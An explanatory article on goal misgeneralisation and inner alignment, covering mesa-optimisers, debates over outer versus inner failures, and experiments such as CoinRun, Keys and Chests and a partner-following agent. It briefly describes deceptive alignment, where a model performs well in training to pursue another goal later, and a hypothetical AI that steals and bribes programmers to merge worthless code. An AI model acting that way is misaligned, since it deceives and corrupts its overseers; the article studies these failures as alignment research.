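# When learned models generalise as their training objectives intend

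## Background: training objectives and learned goals

In machine learning, generalisation is how well a trained model performs on inputs that were not in its training data. For a model that labels photographs, this means accuracy on new photographs. For a model that acts, such as a game-playing program or a software assistant, generalisation also concerns which goal the model pursues. An agent can keep all its skill in a new setting but use it to pursue a goal that its designers did not choose.

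### How training selects a model

A model is a program with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Its designers choose a base objective, a formula that scores the model's outputs, either as a loss, which should be low, or as a reward, which should be high. A training algorithm, usually some form of gradient descent, repeatedly runs the model on examples, calculates how a small change to each parameter would alter the score, and adjusts all the parameters slightly to improve it. The score depends only on the model's outputs for those examples, so two models that give the same outputs get the same score, even if they work differently inside and would behave differently on other inputs.

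Many different models usually fit the same training data. Suppose that a task has 20 possible inputs, each with a yes-or-no answer, and that the training data supply 15 of the answers. Then 2⁵ = 32 different rules fit the data perfectly, and they disagree only on the other five inputs. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), an introductory text, gives the everyday example of a classifier that can tell cats from dogs by the rule "white means dog" if that rule happens to work on the training pictures.

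Many models can fit the training data equally well, but training produces only one. Whatever makes the training process favour that model over the others is its prior, or inductive bias. The term "prior" comes from Bayesian statistics, where it means the probability that a reasoner gives each hypothesis before seeing the data. Neural-network training seldom contains an explicit prior of this kind, but the network's architecture, penalties on large parameters and the way gradient descent updates the parameters also favour some models over others. A common example is simplicity bias, a tendency to learn simple functions when complicated ones would fit just as well.

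A distribution shift is a difference between the situations a model met in training and those it meets in use. Many of statistical learning theory's guarantees about performance on new examples assume that the examples in training and in use are drawn independently from the same distribution. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, said in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP that this assumption basically never holds in practice, if only because the date advances and the world changes. He did not think that continuing to train the model during use removes the difficulty. The model still responds to each new input before any correction for it, so its response depends on how its earlier training generalises.

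### Base objectives and mesa-objectives

Much of the vocabulary for learned goals comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). It reserves "optimiser" for a system that searches internally through options, such as outputs or plans, for those that score well on an objective represented explicitly inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because its designer, rather than the cap, did the searching.

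The training algorithm is an optimiser because it searches through parameter settings for those that do best by some standard. Hubinger and colleagues call the algorithm the base optimiser and the standard the base objective. Sometimes the network it finds also runs a search, for instance by predicting the results of several plans and choosing the best. Such a network is a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek-derived prefix meant as the opposite of "meta", and the standard by which it chooses is its mesa-objective. The term "mesa-optimiser" refers to the whole network and does not imply a separate agent inside it.

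Programmers write the base objective, or train a model to supply it. Nobody writes the mesa-objective. If a mesa-optimiser always finds the best policy by its own standard, the relation between the two is

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big), \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big).$$

Here θ stands for the parameters and π for a policy, a rule that gives an action for each situation. The base optimiser picks the θ whose policy scores best on the base objective. The mesa-objective affects that choice only through the policy it produces, so training shapes the mesa-objective only indirectly.

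A mesa-optimiser's objective can therefore differ from what its designers want in two ways. Outer alignment is the problem of making the base objective match the intended goal, and inner alignment is the problem of making the mesa-objective match the base objective. A mesa-optimiser is robustly aligned if its mesa-objective agrees with the base objective across distributions. It is pseudo-aligned if the two agree on past training data but differ on data it could meet later. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. The agent is rewarded for reaching a door, but in those mazes a reward for reaching something red would have been equivalent. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may go to a door or to a red object. It may also get lost, which is a failure of skill and gives little evidence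 about its goal.

Pseudo-alignment takes several forms. In proxy alignment, the mesa-objective is correlated with the base objective in training. For example, a cleaning robot's mesa-objective might be to maximise the number of times it sweeps a dusty floor. It cleans well until it discovers that it can scatter the dust and sweep again. In approximate alignment, the mesa-objective is a slightly inaccurate copy of the base objective, as when a network is too small to represent it exactly. In suboptimality alignment, a mistake keeps the behaviour good. A cleaning robot might have the mesa-objective of minimising the amount of stuff in existence, and mistakenly believe that cleaning destroys dirt. It will clean for as long as it holds that belief, so a better understanding of the world will make it a worse cleaner. Hubinger and colleagues also describe deceptive alignment, in which a model with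 another goal performs well in training as a means of achieving that goal later.

### Why training might produce optimisers

Many tasks do not require a learned search. For example, a few fixed rules are enough to play noughts and crosses perfectly. Developers also tend to use far more computation to train a model than to run it, which favours heuristics worked out during training over search at run time. Hubinger and colleagues argue that search becomes more useful as the environment becomes more varied, and they use a small model to explain why.

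Suppose that an environment contains N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. Measure optimisation in bits, where one bit halves the set of candidate policies. Training has P bits to spend. A model that can apply x bits of search whenever it meets a situation costs f(x) bits to find, and the remaining P − f(x) bits go into ready-made responses, spread over all N situations. Each situation then receives

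$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

This is greatest where f′(x) = N, provided that each further bit of search uses more of the budget P than the last and P is large enough to reach that point. The best amount of search therefore rises with N. Suppose P is 1,000 and f(x) is x². With 10 kinds of situation, the best x is 5, and each situation gets 97.5 bits from ready-made responses and 5 from search. With 40 kinds, the best x is 20, and each situation gets 15 bits from ready-made responses and 20 from search. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. The assumption that no two situations can share a policy matters most, since heuristics that carry over between situations would reduce the advantage of search.

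A preference for simplicity also favours search. The list of turns through one long maze is long, while a general procedure for solving mazes is fairly short, so a base optimiser with a strong enough simplicity bias might find the general procedure even if training contained only that maze. A penalty on running time has the opposite effect, because it rewards working things out in advance. Tasks that involve people may also favour search, because people often choose among options to reach a goal, and a model that can reason about such choices could use the same process to make its own.

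Training may not be able to find a search algorithm even if one would score well. Gradient descent changes a model in small steps, so it needs a path of models along which the score improves more or less continuously, and a partial search algorithm may not improve the score. Such a path is more likely in large networks and in networks that can store intermediate results. Engineers can reduce the pressure on a model to learn search by building a search routine in by hand, as they did for the strongest chess and Go programs.

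In 2019 all of this was argued without a clear example. Later work has come closer to supplying one in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares and cannot pull them back. The networks learned by model-free reinforcement learning, from reward alone, without being given a planning routine or a model of the game. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that suggests an internal planning process based on search. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of the mechanism. It identifies "path channels", parts of the network's memory in which a high value at a square means that a box there will move in a particular direction. Wiping the stored values from the 59 path channels reduced the share of puzzles solved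 by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels and 41.3% for 37 path channels chosen at random. The network extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and prunes those that run into obstacles. The strongest candidate path then suppresses the others.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that agentic mesa-optimisers exist. They also report a small mismatch between the network's internal standard and its reward. The reward deducts 0.1 for every step, but the values in the path channels do not record path length, and the network usually takes the shorter route only because shorter paths connect first. They make a strong case that the network plans, but a weaker one that it has an explicit objective, since what they found resembles a value function but does not behave quite like one. They also studied only one small architecture playing one game, and they consider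 it unresolved whether modern AI agents internally optimise a goal.

### The analogy with evolution

Hubinger and colleagues use biological evolution to illustrate this scheme. Natural selection is the base optimiser, and its objective is roughly inclusive genetic fitness, an organism's success in passing on its genes, partly through relatives. Most organisms, such as plants, carry out routines that selection fixed in advance. Humans also plan, but they do so for food, company, comfort and much else, and rarely to spread their genes. When a couple decide not to have children, they use abilities that selection produced, but their choice scores poorly on inclusive genetic fitness.

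The analogy with human evolution is weak in several places. Hubinger and colleagues do not expect it to survive close scrutiny, and offer it as an evocative picture and, to some extent, a proof of possibility. Natural selection acts on DNA, which shapes the brain only indirectly, and this favours a compact brain design. Gradient descent instead sets each parameter of a network directly. Early humans also could not have learned from their senses that genes exist, so a desire to spread them would have had to be inborn, along with much knowledge of biology. A model's training data may contain much more information about its base objective. On AXRP, Hubinger warned that relying on the human case can easily lead people astray. The analogy shows only that a selection process can produce a capable optimiser with different aims, and gives no estimate of how often neural-network training does so.

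### Goals without internal search

A model's goal can matter even if the model is not a mesa-optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues define a system's behavioural objective as the objective it appears to optimise, or more formally, the one that perfect inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour, would recover. A thermostat, for example, appears to optimise for a steady temperature. On the AXRP podcast, Hubinger gave the example of OpenAI Five, a set of agents that played the video game Dota 2 at roughly professional level. He guessed that they were mostly a collection of heuristics and did little search, but their play was clearly directed at winning.

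Attributing a goal to a system is useful when the goal is a shorter description than a list of the system's actions and predicts what it will do in situations nobody has yet observed. Without these conditions, any system, even a bottle cap, could be said to optimise perfectly the objective of doing exactly what it does. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent to which a goal can usefully be attributed. In training, it collected a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a video-game level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, generally ignoring the coin. The goal "go right" predicts this behaviour, unlike "get the coin", whether or not the network contains a search.

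Langosco and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralisation, the competent pursuit of an unintended goal in new situations, from mesa-optimisation, which they say their experiments do not demonstrate. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) likewise defines goal misgeneralisation by a policy's behaviour, so the definition also covers policies that do not plan with an explicit model of the world.

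Hubinger defended the narrower definition, based on internal search, arguing that behaviour in training does not determine how a model will generalise. If two models act alike on every training example, which one training produces depends only on the prior, which applies to their internal structure and may, for instance, favour the simpler mechanism. Behaviour in new situations is enough to establish that a model has learned the wrong goal, but predicting how it will behave before those situations arise requires some account of the kind of mechanism training produces.

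### The claim that priors and data suffice

On 24 May 2022 Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher, posted *Explaining inner alignment to myself* on the forum LessWrong. The post recasts the 2019 argument in terms of statistical learning theory and treats inner misalignment as poor generalisation in the learning of a goal. One of its headings states a condition for good generalisation:

*Generalization ⇔ accurate priors + diverse data*

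The double arrow means "if and only if", so the claim, read strictly, is that a learning process generalises well exactly when it has both an accurate prior and diverse data. Gillen uses "prior" to mean all the inductive biases of a training procedure, even one that doesn't look Bayesian. Diverse data rule out candidate models that fail in unusual situations, and an accurate prior helps the learning process choose well among the rest.

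Gillen gives the example of an assistant trained with a reward that is assumed to be correct. When asked to buy a stapler, the assistant is rewarded for ordering one and penalised for stealing one. When asked to kill someone, it is rewarded for not doing so. After training, a user asks it to pay someone else to commit a murder. If the prior assigns similar values to similar sequences of actions, the request resembles buying a stapler, and the assistant may comply. If the prior assigns similar values to similar outcomes, the request resembles the killing, and the assistant refuses. Both priors fit the training examples. Gillen says a designer who wants the assistant to refuse can supply a prior that compares outcomes or add examples of paid killing to the training data.

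## Stating the intended goal and recognising a different one

To judge whether a model has learned the wrong goal, one needs to know what the base objective would reward in the new situation. This is easy for some objectives. If a game's code adds 10 points whenever the player touches a coin, it does so anywhere in the level, even if every coin in training lay at the end. A loss on labelled photographs, however, compares the model's answer with a label, so it is undefined for a photograph that nobody has labelled.

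When the reward comes from human feedback, it is harder to tell whether the designers specified the wrong objective or the system learned the wrong goal. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, imagine an AI system that proposes changes to software. Programmers compare its proposals and merge the good ones, and their judgements supply the reward. Later the system steals money and bribes people to click the "merge" button on worthless proposals. If the base objective is to obtain clicks, bribed clicks score well and the designers specified the wrong objective. But if it is to satisfy a programmer's honest judgement, bribed clicks score badly and the system has learned the wrong goal. Nobody took a bribe during training, so both descriptions fit every reward the programmers gave, and training would have produced the same system under either. In the story, the designers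 also train a second network to predict the programmers' preferences. This network can score any proposal, but its score for an unfamiliar kind of proposal depends on how it generalises.

### Whether an objective needs a distribution

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues that a training objective has no definite meaning apart from the data. In *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*, he claims that if the training algorithm optimises successfully, any failure to generalise from training to use is an outer alignment failure. He applies this to evolution and counts masturbation as an inner alignment failure, since early humans could masturbate and natural selection could have acted against it. He counts birth control as an outer alignment failure because early humans had no modern contraceptives, so natural selection could not act on how people responded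 to them.

Wentworth set out the reasoning in a comment on Abram Demski's *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021). Suppose a classifier learns to label images "true" or "false". If its designers write an objective that swaps the two labels before calculating the error, the classifier will learn the opposite of what they want, and the fault is plainly in the objective. But they would get exactly the same classifier if they left the objective alone and swapped the labels in the data set. Wentworth concludes that no line separates a bad objective from bad data. He adds that engineers routinely use one loss function on many data sets and get models that do completely different things.

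Wentworth treats the objective, the data and the prior together as part of the question of what the designers want. If the designers answer that question correctly, the best model by their standard is aligned. The only problem left for inner alignment is imperfect search, where training fails to find the best model and a learned optimiser may exploit the failure.

The label example is convincing for labelled data, where the labels are the only statement of the task. A coded reward leaves more to separate. Let R(π, x) be the reward that a policy π earns on level x of a game, and let D be a distribution over levels. Training tries to maximise the average

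$$J_D(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[R(\pi, x)].$$

R has a value on every level, including those that never occur in training, but the average J depends on D. Suppose one policy goes to the coin and always earns 10, while another runs to the right and earns 10 when the coin is at the end of the level and an average of 2 when it is elsewhere. If the coin is at the end of every training level, both policies average 10 in training. If the coin is elsewhere in half the levels met in use, the policy that runs right averages only 6 there. Someone who means R by "the objective" can say that this policy fails at the objective, while someone who means the training average has to say that the policy met the objective perfectly and that the objective was inadequate.

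In the same discussion, Demski defended Hubinger's view that errors caused by a distribution shift deserve their own category. He replied that Wentworth's scheme suits problems that come with everything needed to score each candidate, whereas machine learning more often involves what he called optimisation under uncertainty, in which some of that information is missing. The training process fills the gap through its prior and the way it searches, and Demski and Hubinger locate the inner alignment problem there. Demski added that a single failure can be both outer and inner.

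Wentworth accepted that there might be overlap but thought it supported his own scheme, because the designers have to work out what they want in any case, and after that only imperfect search remains. Demski answered that the problem of a bad prior needs its own solution, however it is classified. By the end, both found it plausible that one could separate what an objective refers to from the uncertainty about it. Neither had a formal way to do this, and Wentworth remained unconvinced that "optimisation under uncertainty" was the right idea.

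Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, avoids the question in *Outer vs inner misalignment* by sorting failures by their cause. The policy receives no further training in the test environment, so its behaviour there depends on the rewards it received in training and how it generalises from them, not on how anyone would evaluate the reward there. Ngo therefore attributes outer failures mainly to incorrect training rewards and inner failures mainly to inductive biases. This bases the classification on actual events, but it gives no clear answer when slightly wrong rewards and unhelpful inductive biases both contributed. A designer can correct wrong feedback, but if the feedback is correct and still leaves the goal open, the designer needs more varied data or different inductive biases.

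### Telling three failures apart

A model that did well in training can behave badly in use for three main reasons. Its designers may have specified the wrong objective, it may have lost its capability in the new situation, or it may be pursuing the wrong goal.

An investigator can start by checking the feedback the model received in training. If it rewarded behaviour the designers did not want, the specification was wrong. If the reward is code, the investigator can also use it to score the bad behaviour in the new situation. Langosco and colleagues point out that a model exploiting a badly specified reward scores highly on it, whereas a model that has misgeneralised its goal scores poorly.

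If the feedback was sound, the next step is to check whether the model is still competent in the new setting. A game-playing agent might still avoid obstacles and plan routes, or it might get stuck. Shah and colleagues require that, in their examples of goal misgeneralisation, the model clearly keeps some capabilities in the new setting. They also require its new behaviour to be close to optimal for some non-trivial task, because otherwise there is no particular goal to attribute to the model.

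One agent that Shah and colleagues examined produced two of these failures in different tests. It had to visit five coloured spheres in a three-dimensional world full of obstacles, in an order that changed each episode. It earned a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. In training, a partner bot that knew the order was sometimes present and might disappear partway through the episode. The agent learned to follow the bot, remember the order and carry on alone.

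In one test, the researchers turned the agent's view upside down. It got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, so it had lost its capability. In another, they replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere next. The agent followed it skilfully past the obstacles, collected repeated penalties, and scored far worse than a random policy. Its input included its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to notice the mistake and start exploring. The training reward was correct and the agent could still find its way around, so the researchers inferred that its goal was to follow the partner.

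This case is especially strong evidence because the agent came from a separate project on learning from others, and nobody had designed it to fail. The agent received no reward for following its partner, although training included an additional loss for predicting the partner's relative position, which may have made following easier to learn. The two tests also show why the distinction matters. An agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have scored a total of 0 or 1, so this agent's competence made its result much worse.

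Sometimes the record of feedback is too poor to show whether a model misgeneralised or its specification was wrong. OpenAI fine-tuned InstructGPT, a language model, on human preferences so that it would be helpful, truthful and harmless. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without being caught, it gave detailed advice. Shah and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning included few harmful questions, so the goal of giving an informative answer fitted the training data as well as the intended goal did. But OpenAI had told raters to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness, so they might have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the specification was wrong. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings of such answers were inconsistent, and Shah and colleagues list the model only as a possible example of goal misgeneralisation.

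### Two definitions of goal misgeneralisation

The 2022 conference version of Langosco and colleagues' paper makes "pursuing a goal" precise for reinforcement learning. It uses a framework from Laurent Orseau and colleagues that compares two explanations of a system's behaviour. One treats the system as an agent with a goal. The other treats it as a device, a fixed rule that responds to each observation without reference to any goal. Let τ be a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions that a system produces. The probability of τ under each explanation is

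$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d).$$

In the agent mixture on the left, η(R) is the prior probability that the agent's goal is the reward function R. The other factor is the probability that an agent with this goal would produce τ. This second probability is often taken to be proportional to exp(R(τ)), so trajectories with more reward are more probable. The device mixture on the right does the same for all the fixed rules d under consideration.

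A policy undergoes goal misgeneralisation, by this definition, if it earns low reward in the new environment and the trajectories it produces there have, on average, a higher probability under the agent mixture than under the device mixture. Bayes' rule then indicates which goals the behaviour supports:

$$\eta_{\text{agt}}(R \mid \tau) \propto p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R).$$

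Langosco and colleagues checked the definition on a 20-by-20 grid, where each possible goal was to reach a particular square. They wrote procedures to generate four kinds of path, so they knew the right classification in advance. In the table, a lower negative log probability means the explanation fits the path better.

| Path | −log probability as agent | −log probability as device | Probability that it is an agent |
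|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its training position, shortest path to it | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, shortest path to the old position | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Start moved, random steps unless the path meets the memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Start and goal moved, shortest path to the new goal | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The path to the old position meets the definition because it counts as the work of an agent and misses the reward, while the random wandering does not meet it. This is a fair but easy check of the formula. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to choose, and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in large environments. For their video-game experiments, they watched what the trained agents did and proposed a goal that explained it.

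The definition from Shah and colleagues covers any learning system, with or without rewards. It relies on an account of capability that they call provisional. A model is capable of a task in some setting if people can tune it to do the task well there in little time compared with teaching it from scratch. The tuning might be a better prompt or a little extra training. A model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if the model already does the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when, in the test setting, the model has the capabilities needed for the intended goal, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one.

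They illustrate it with an assistant that books flights for a user called Alice. The assistant scores each flight by a weighted sum of its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night. Alice's true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three, and stops most of all. The assistant learns from two of her past choices. In one, she chose a non-stop night flight costing 7 units over a one-stop night flight costing 4 and a one-stop day flight costing 8. In the other, she chose a non-stop night flight costing 8 over a one-stop night flight costing 5 and a one-stop day flight costing 7.

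Both choices fit Alice's weights, but they also fit the weights 1, −5 and 2, which describe someone who likes expensive night flights. With these weights, the flight she chose gets a score of 9 in the first case, against 1 and 3 for the others, and a score of 10 in the second, against 2 for each of the others. If an assistant with these weights later has to choose between a non-stop day flight at 3 and a non-stop night flight at 9, it will book the night flight, which Alice would like less. Shah and colleagues count directly changing the three weights as quick tuning, so the assistant is capable of serving Alice's real goal, and its error is goal misgeneralisation.

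A small change to this example can make the two definitions give different results. Suppose the assistant records only cost and stops, and every flight in the training data leaves by day. It learns the correct weights for both features. When cheap non-stop night flights later become available, it books them every time. The result is poor for Alice, and the goal of cheap, non-stop travel explains the bookings. If we treat each booking as a one-step reinforcement-learning problem, and no simple fixed rule explains the bookings equally well, this is goal misgeneralisation by Langosco and colleagues' definition. It is not goal misgeneralisation by Shah and colleagues' definition, because no setting of the two weights would make the assistant avoid night flights, so it lacks a capability that the intended goal requires.

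The stricter definition gives better guidance here, because examples of Alice refusing night flights would not help until somebody also gave the assistant a way to recognise those flights. Its weakness is that "quickly" is vague, since Shah and colleagues set no limit on how much training counts as tuning, and almost any model can learn a task with enough of it. To show that an agent that ignores coins meets their definition, one would ideally retrain it briefly and see whether it starts to collect them.

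### Agents that kept their skills

The best-known demonstration is the coin-collecting agent from Langosco and colleagues. They trained it on 100,000 program-generated levels of CoinRun, a platform game in which reaching the coin earns 10 points. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end, beside a wall. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent tended to run past it to the end of the level. This behaviour appeared in several training runs with different random starting points.

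To test whether the agent noticed the coin, the researchers estimated how often an agent that ignored it would hit it by accident. Their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than this estimate implied, so the coin may have had a slight influence. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, and their agent earned nearly the same reward when the coin was invisible as when it was visible. This suggests that their agent picked up coins mainly because they were in its way.

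Running to the end of a level is consistent with more than one goal. The agent might be trying to move right, or to reach the wall that stood beside every training coin. To decide between these, Langosco and colleagues examined the agent's two parts: the actor, which chooses actions, and the critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from each situation. The actor learns from the critic's estimates.

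The researchers compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. A map of the pixels that most affected the estimates highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin. The critic had apparently learned to assign high value to the place beside the wall.

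The researchers then made the end wall passable. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent stood just to the left of the wall, so an actor with the same goal would have stopped there or turned back. Instead, the agent kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. This behaviour fits the goal "move right", which the designers did not intend and the critic's estimates did not support. A critic with accurate values might therefore not be enough, because the actor could still learn a proxy for them.

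In CoinRun, the proxy goal and the intended goal led to the same behaviour throughout training. The Keys and Chests experiment shows that the match need not be exact. Langosco and colleagues put an agent in a maze containing keys and chests. Opening a chest uses up one key, and only opening chests earns reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. With four keys and eight chests, for example, the agent can open only four chests, and each key it finds lets it open one more. Searching for keys is therefore an excellent strategy.

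The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still collected every key before opening the last chest, which delayed its reward. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed how many keys it was carrying. The researchers inferred that its goal was to collect as many keys as possible and sometimes visit chests. They suggest that keys were easier to learn about because the agent came across them more often than it earned reward. In the same paper, they report that mouse-like agents in a maze can learn to seek a location instead of cheese, or a colour instead of a shape.

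### Failures without a separate test or further training

In the preceding examples the researchers changed the environment. An agent can also bring about a distribution shift through its own actions, as Shah and colleagues showed with an agent that earned a point for each tree it cut down. It lived on a grid of 10 by 10 squares with at most ten trees. When fewer than ten remained, the chance that a new one would appear was

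$$r = \max\!\left(r_{\min},\; r_{\max}\,\frac{\log(1+n)}{\log(1+10)}\right),$$

where n is the number of trees left, r_max is 0.3 and r_min is one in a million. The chance is about 0.22 with five trees and 0.09 with one, but with none it falls to one in a million. An agent that wants many trees over a long period should therefore leave most of them standing.

The environment never reset, and the agent learned continuously as it acted. At first it rarely managed to cut down a tree, so trees were plentiful and every improvement in its cutting raised its reward. Its experience up to then fitted both "cut trees sustainably" and "cut trees as fast as possible". As it became skilled, it usually cut down every tree and then received almost no reward for a long period. It eventually learned to leave trees alone when they were scarce, and after that there were usually six to nine standing. In other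 runs, with r_min set to zero, the trees never came back, so the agent could not recover. Continued training can therefore correct a wrong goal, provided that the first mistake does no permanent damage.

The same researchers gave an example without reinforcement learning, using Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They prompted it with ten sample conversations in which a computer evaluated sums such as x + y − 3, each with exactly two unknown values. The computer asked the user for each value in turn and then gave the result. Gopher learned the task from the prompt, with no change to its parameters.

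Gopher produced the right number of questions for new sums with one or three unknowns, but it also produced an unnecessary question when there were no unknowns. For 6 + 2, its first response was "What's 6?", and it gave the correct answer after the user replied. The researchers inferred that its goal was to ask the user at least one question before answering. Gopher's arithmetic was imperfect but good enough for this sum, and the prompt stated that the computer gives the result when all the values are known. However, none of the ten examples showed the computer answering immediately, and they evidently influenced Gopher more than the written description did.

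Most of these demonstrations were built to produce the failure. Shah and colleagues say that such examples reveal little about how often it happens in practice, and they call for systematic studies. The demonstrations do show that the failure can happen with a correct reward, in more than one kind of learning system. Some of the situations were quite ordinary. Shah and colleagues trained another agent to collect apples and use shields against monsters. When the game merely lasted longer than in training, the agent kept gathering shields after the monsters were gone.

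### Two conditions that goal misgeneralisation requires

Langosco and colleagues propose two conditions that must hold before a reinforcement-learning agent can misgeneralise its goal. The training environment must be varied enough for the agent to acquire robust capabilities, and there must be a proxy goal whose reward correlates with the intended reward in training but diverges from it in the new environment.

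Variety is necessary because an agent trained on a few fixed levels tends to memorise sequences of actions. In a new level it will walk into walls, which is a failure of capability. A proxy is necessary because the agent did well in training, so whatever goal its behaviour now suggests must have been compatible with high reward there. The proxy does not have to correlate perfectly with reward, as the keys example shows.

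When both conditions hold, the failure is possible but not certain. In the CoinRun training levels, going to the coin earned as much as running to the right, so the reward did not prevent the agent from learning to go to the coin. The outcome depends on the prior and, as Shah and colleagues add, partly on chance, such as the random initial values of the parameters.

Langosco and colleagues consider both conditions easy to meet, since nearly every real problem needs varied training and complex environments contain many proxies. They expect a model to learn a proxy instead of the intended goal when the proxy depends on simpler features or supplies reward more often.

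The condition about variety also qualifies the claim that diverse data lead to good generalisation. The CoinRun agent trained on 100,000 levels with different layouts, enemies and obstacles. This variety gave it skills that worked in levels it had never seen, but it used them to run past the coin. The reward could not distinguish the two goals because the coin's position never varied in training.

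## Finding rival goals that the training data cannot separate

Anyone who examined the CoinRun levels before training could have spotted the rival goal, and designers can check other training setups the same way. They first list the features that every rewarded outcome in the training data shares, such as a place, a colour or a person's approval. They then treat each feature as a goal and work out whether an agent that pursued only that goal would earn the highest possible reward in every training situation. If it would, the data cannot rule the goal out. The goal is dangerous if an agent pursuing it would score poorly on the intended goal in some other situation.

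### The cheese in the corner

In a five-by-five maze with no inner walls, a mouse moves one cell at a time, up, down, left or right. It earns a reward when it first reaches a piece of cheese, and the reward shrinks with every step it takes. In all the training mazes, the cheese is in the top-left corner. A reward for reaching that corner would give every policy exactly the same score as a reward for reaching the cheese, however long training lasts and wherever the mouse starts.

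Many other goals also fit the training data. Suppose a goal is a rule that assigns a target cell to each position of the cheese. Training fixes the target only when the cheese is in the corner, which leaves 25 possible targets for each of the other 24 positions. So 25²⁴ rules, or about 3.6 × 10³³, fit all the data. That is too many to list, and nearly all of them are arbitrary. A useful list contains only the few that the learning process might plausibly produce, so writing one already requires some idea of the prior.

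Moving the cheese usually separates "reach the cheese" from "reach the corner", but not always. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give a test for this. Let R be the intended goal, R̃ the proxy goal, and V(π; θ) the average total reward that policy π earns in level θ, with later rewards counting for less. The level is non-distinguishing if

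$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta) \;\subseteq\; \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta),$$

which means that every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal. Training in such a level never penalises a mouse for pursuing the proxy perfectly. The condition runs in only one direction, because the designers do not mind if some cheese-seeking policies do badly at reaching the corner.

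Suppose the mouse starts in the bottom-right corner and the cheese is in the centre. Of the 70 shortest routes to the top-left corner, 36 pass through the centre, so a mouse heading for the corner might reach the cheese by chance. The other 34 miss the cheese, so the level can distinguish the goals. Now suppose the mouse starts in the top-right corner and the cheese is between the two top corners. The only shortest route to the top-left corner passes through the cheese, so the level cannot distinguish the goals. From this start, the designers could move the cheese to 23 new cells, of which 20 separate the goals and 3 do not. Inner walls that leave only one route to the corner can create more exceptions.

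### A causal description of training and use

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes such ambiguities in a form that applies well beyond mazes. It uses causal influence diagrams, which are graphs whose arrows run from causes to effects. Some variables describe the environment, and each has a probability distribution that depends on its direct causes. Others represent the agent's decisions and the utility, which is a score for how good those decisions are. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the agent observes the variable before deciding. A policy gives the probability of each decision for each possible observation.

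The maze fits this framework if the mouse's only choice is its destination. Let C be the cell that contains the cheese and D the cell that the mouse chooses after seeing C. The intended utility U is 1 if D = C and 0 otherwise. The proxy utility Ũ is 1 if D is the top-left corner and 0 otherwise. In training, C is always the top-left corner.

An intervention replaces the probability rule of one or more variables. For example, the designers might change the rule for C from "always the corner" to "each of the 25 cells with equal probability". Friedl and colleagues represent every distribution shift as an intervention σ. They write S for the set of distributions available in training, which is usually much smaller than the set of all possible interventions.

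They define an agent as a map from interventions to policies. Their example is a system that answers questions about the weather from a station's measurements. If it learns that the wind gauge has jammed and always shows "no wind", it should adopt a new policy and estimate the wind from the other measurements. An agent is robustly capable on a set of distributions, with respect to some utility, if its policy for each distribution is optimal for that utility.

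Three definitions follow from this.

- Goal-environment ambiguity: the training environment is ambiguous between U and Ũ if, for every σ in S, the two utilities have the same set of optimal policies.
- Substantial divergence: Ũ substantially diverges from U if there is some σ for which every policy that maximises Ũ is very suboptimal by U.
- Goal misgeneralisation: an agent misgeneralises its goal on new distributions if it is robustly capable on S with respect to U, and is robustly capable on the new distributions with respect to some other utility Ũ, but its policies there are very suboptimal by U.

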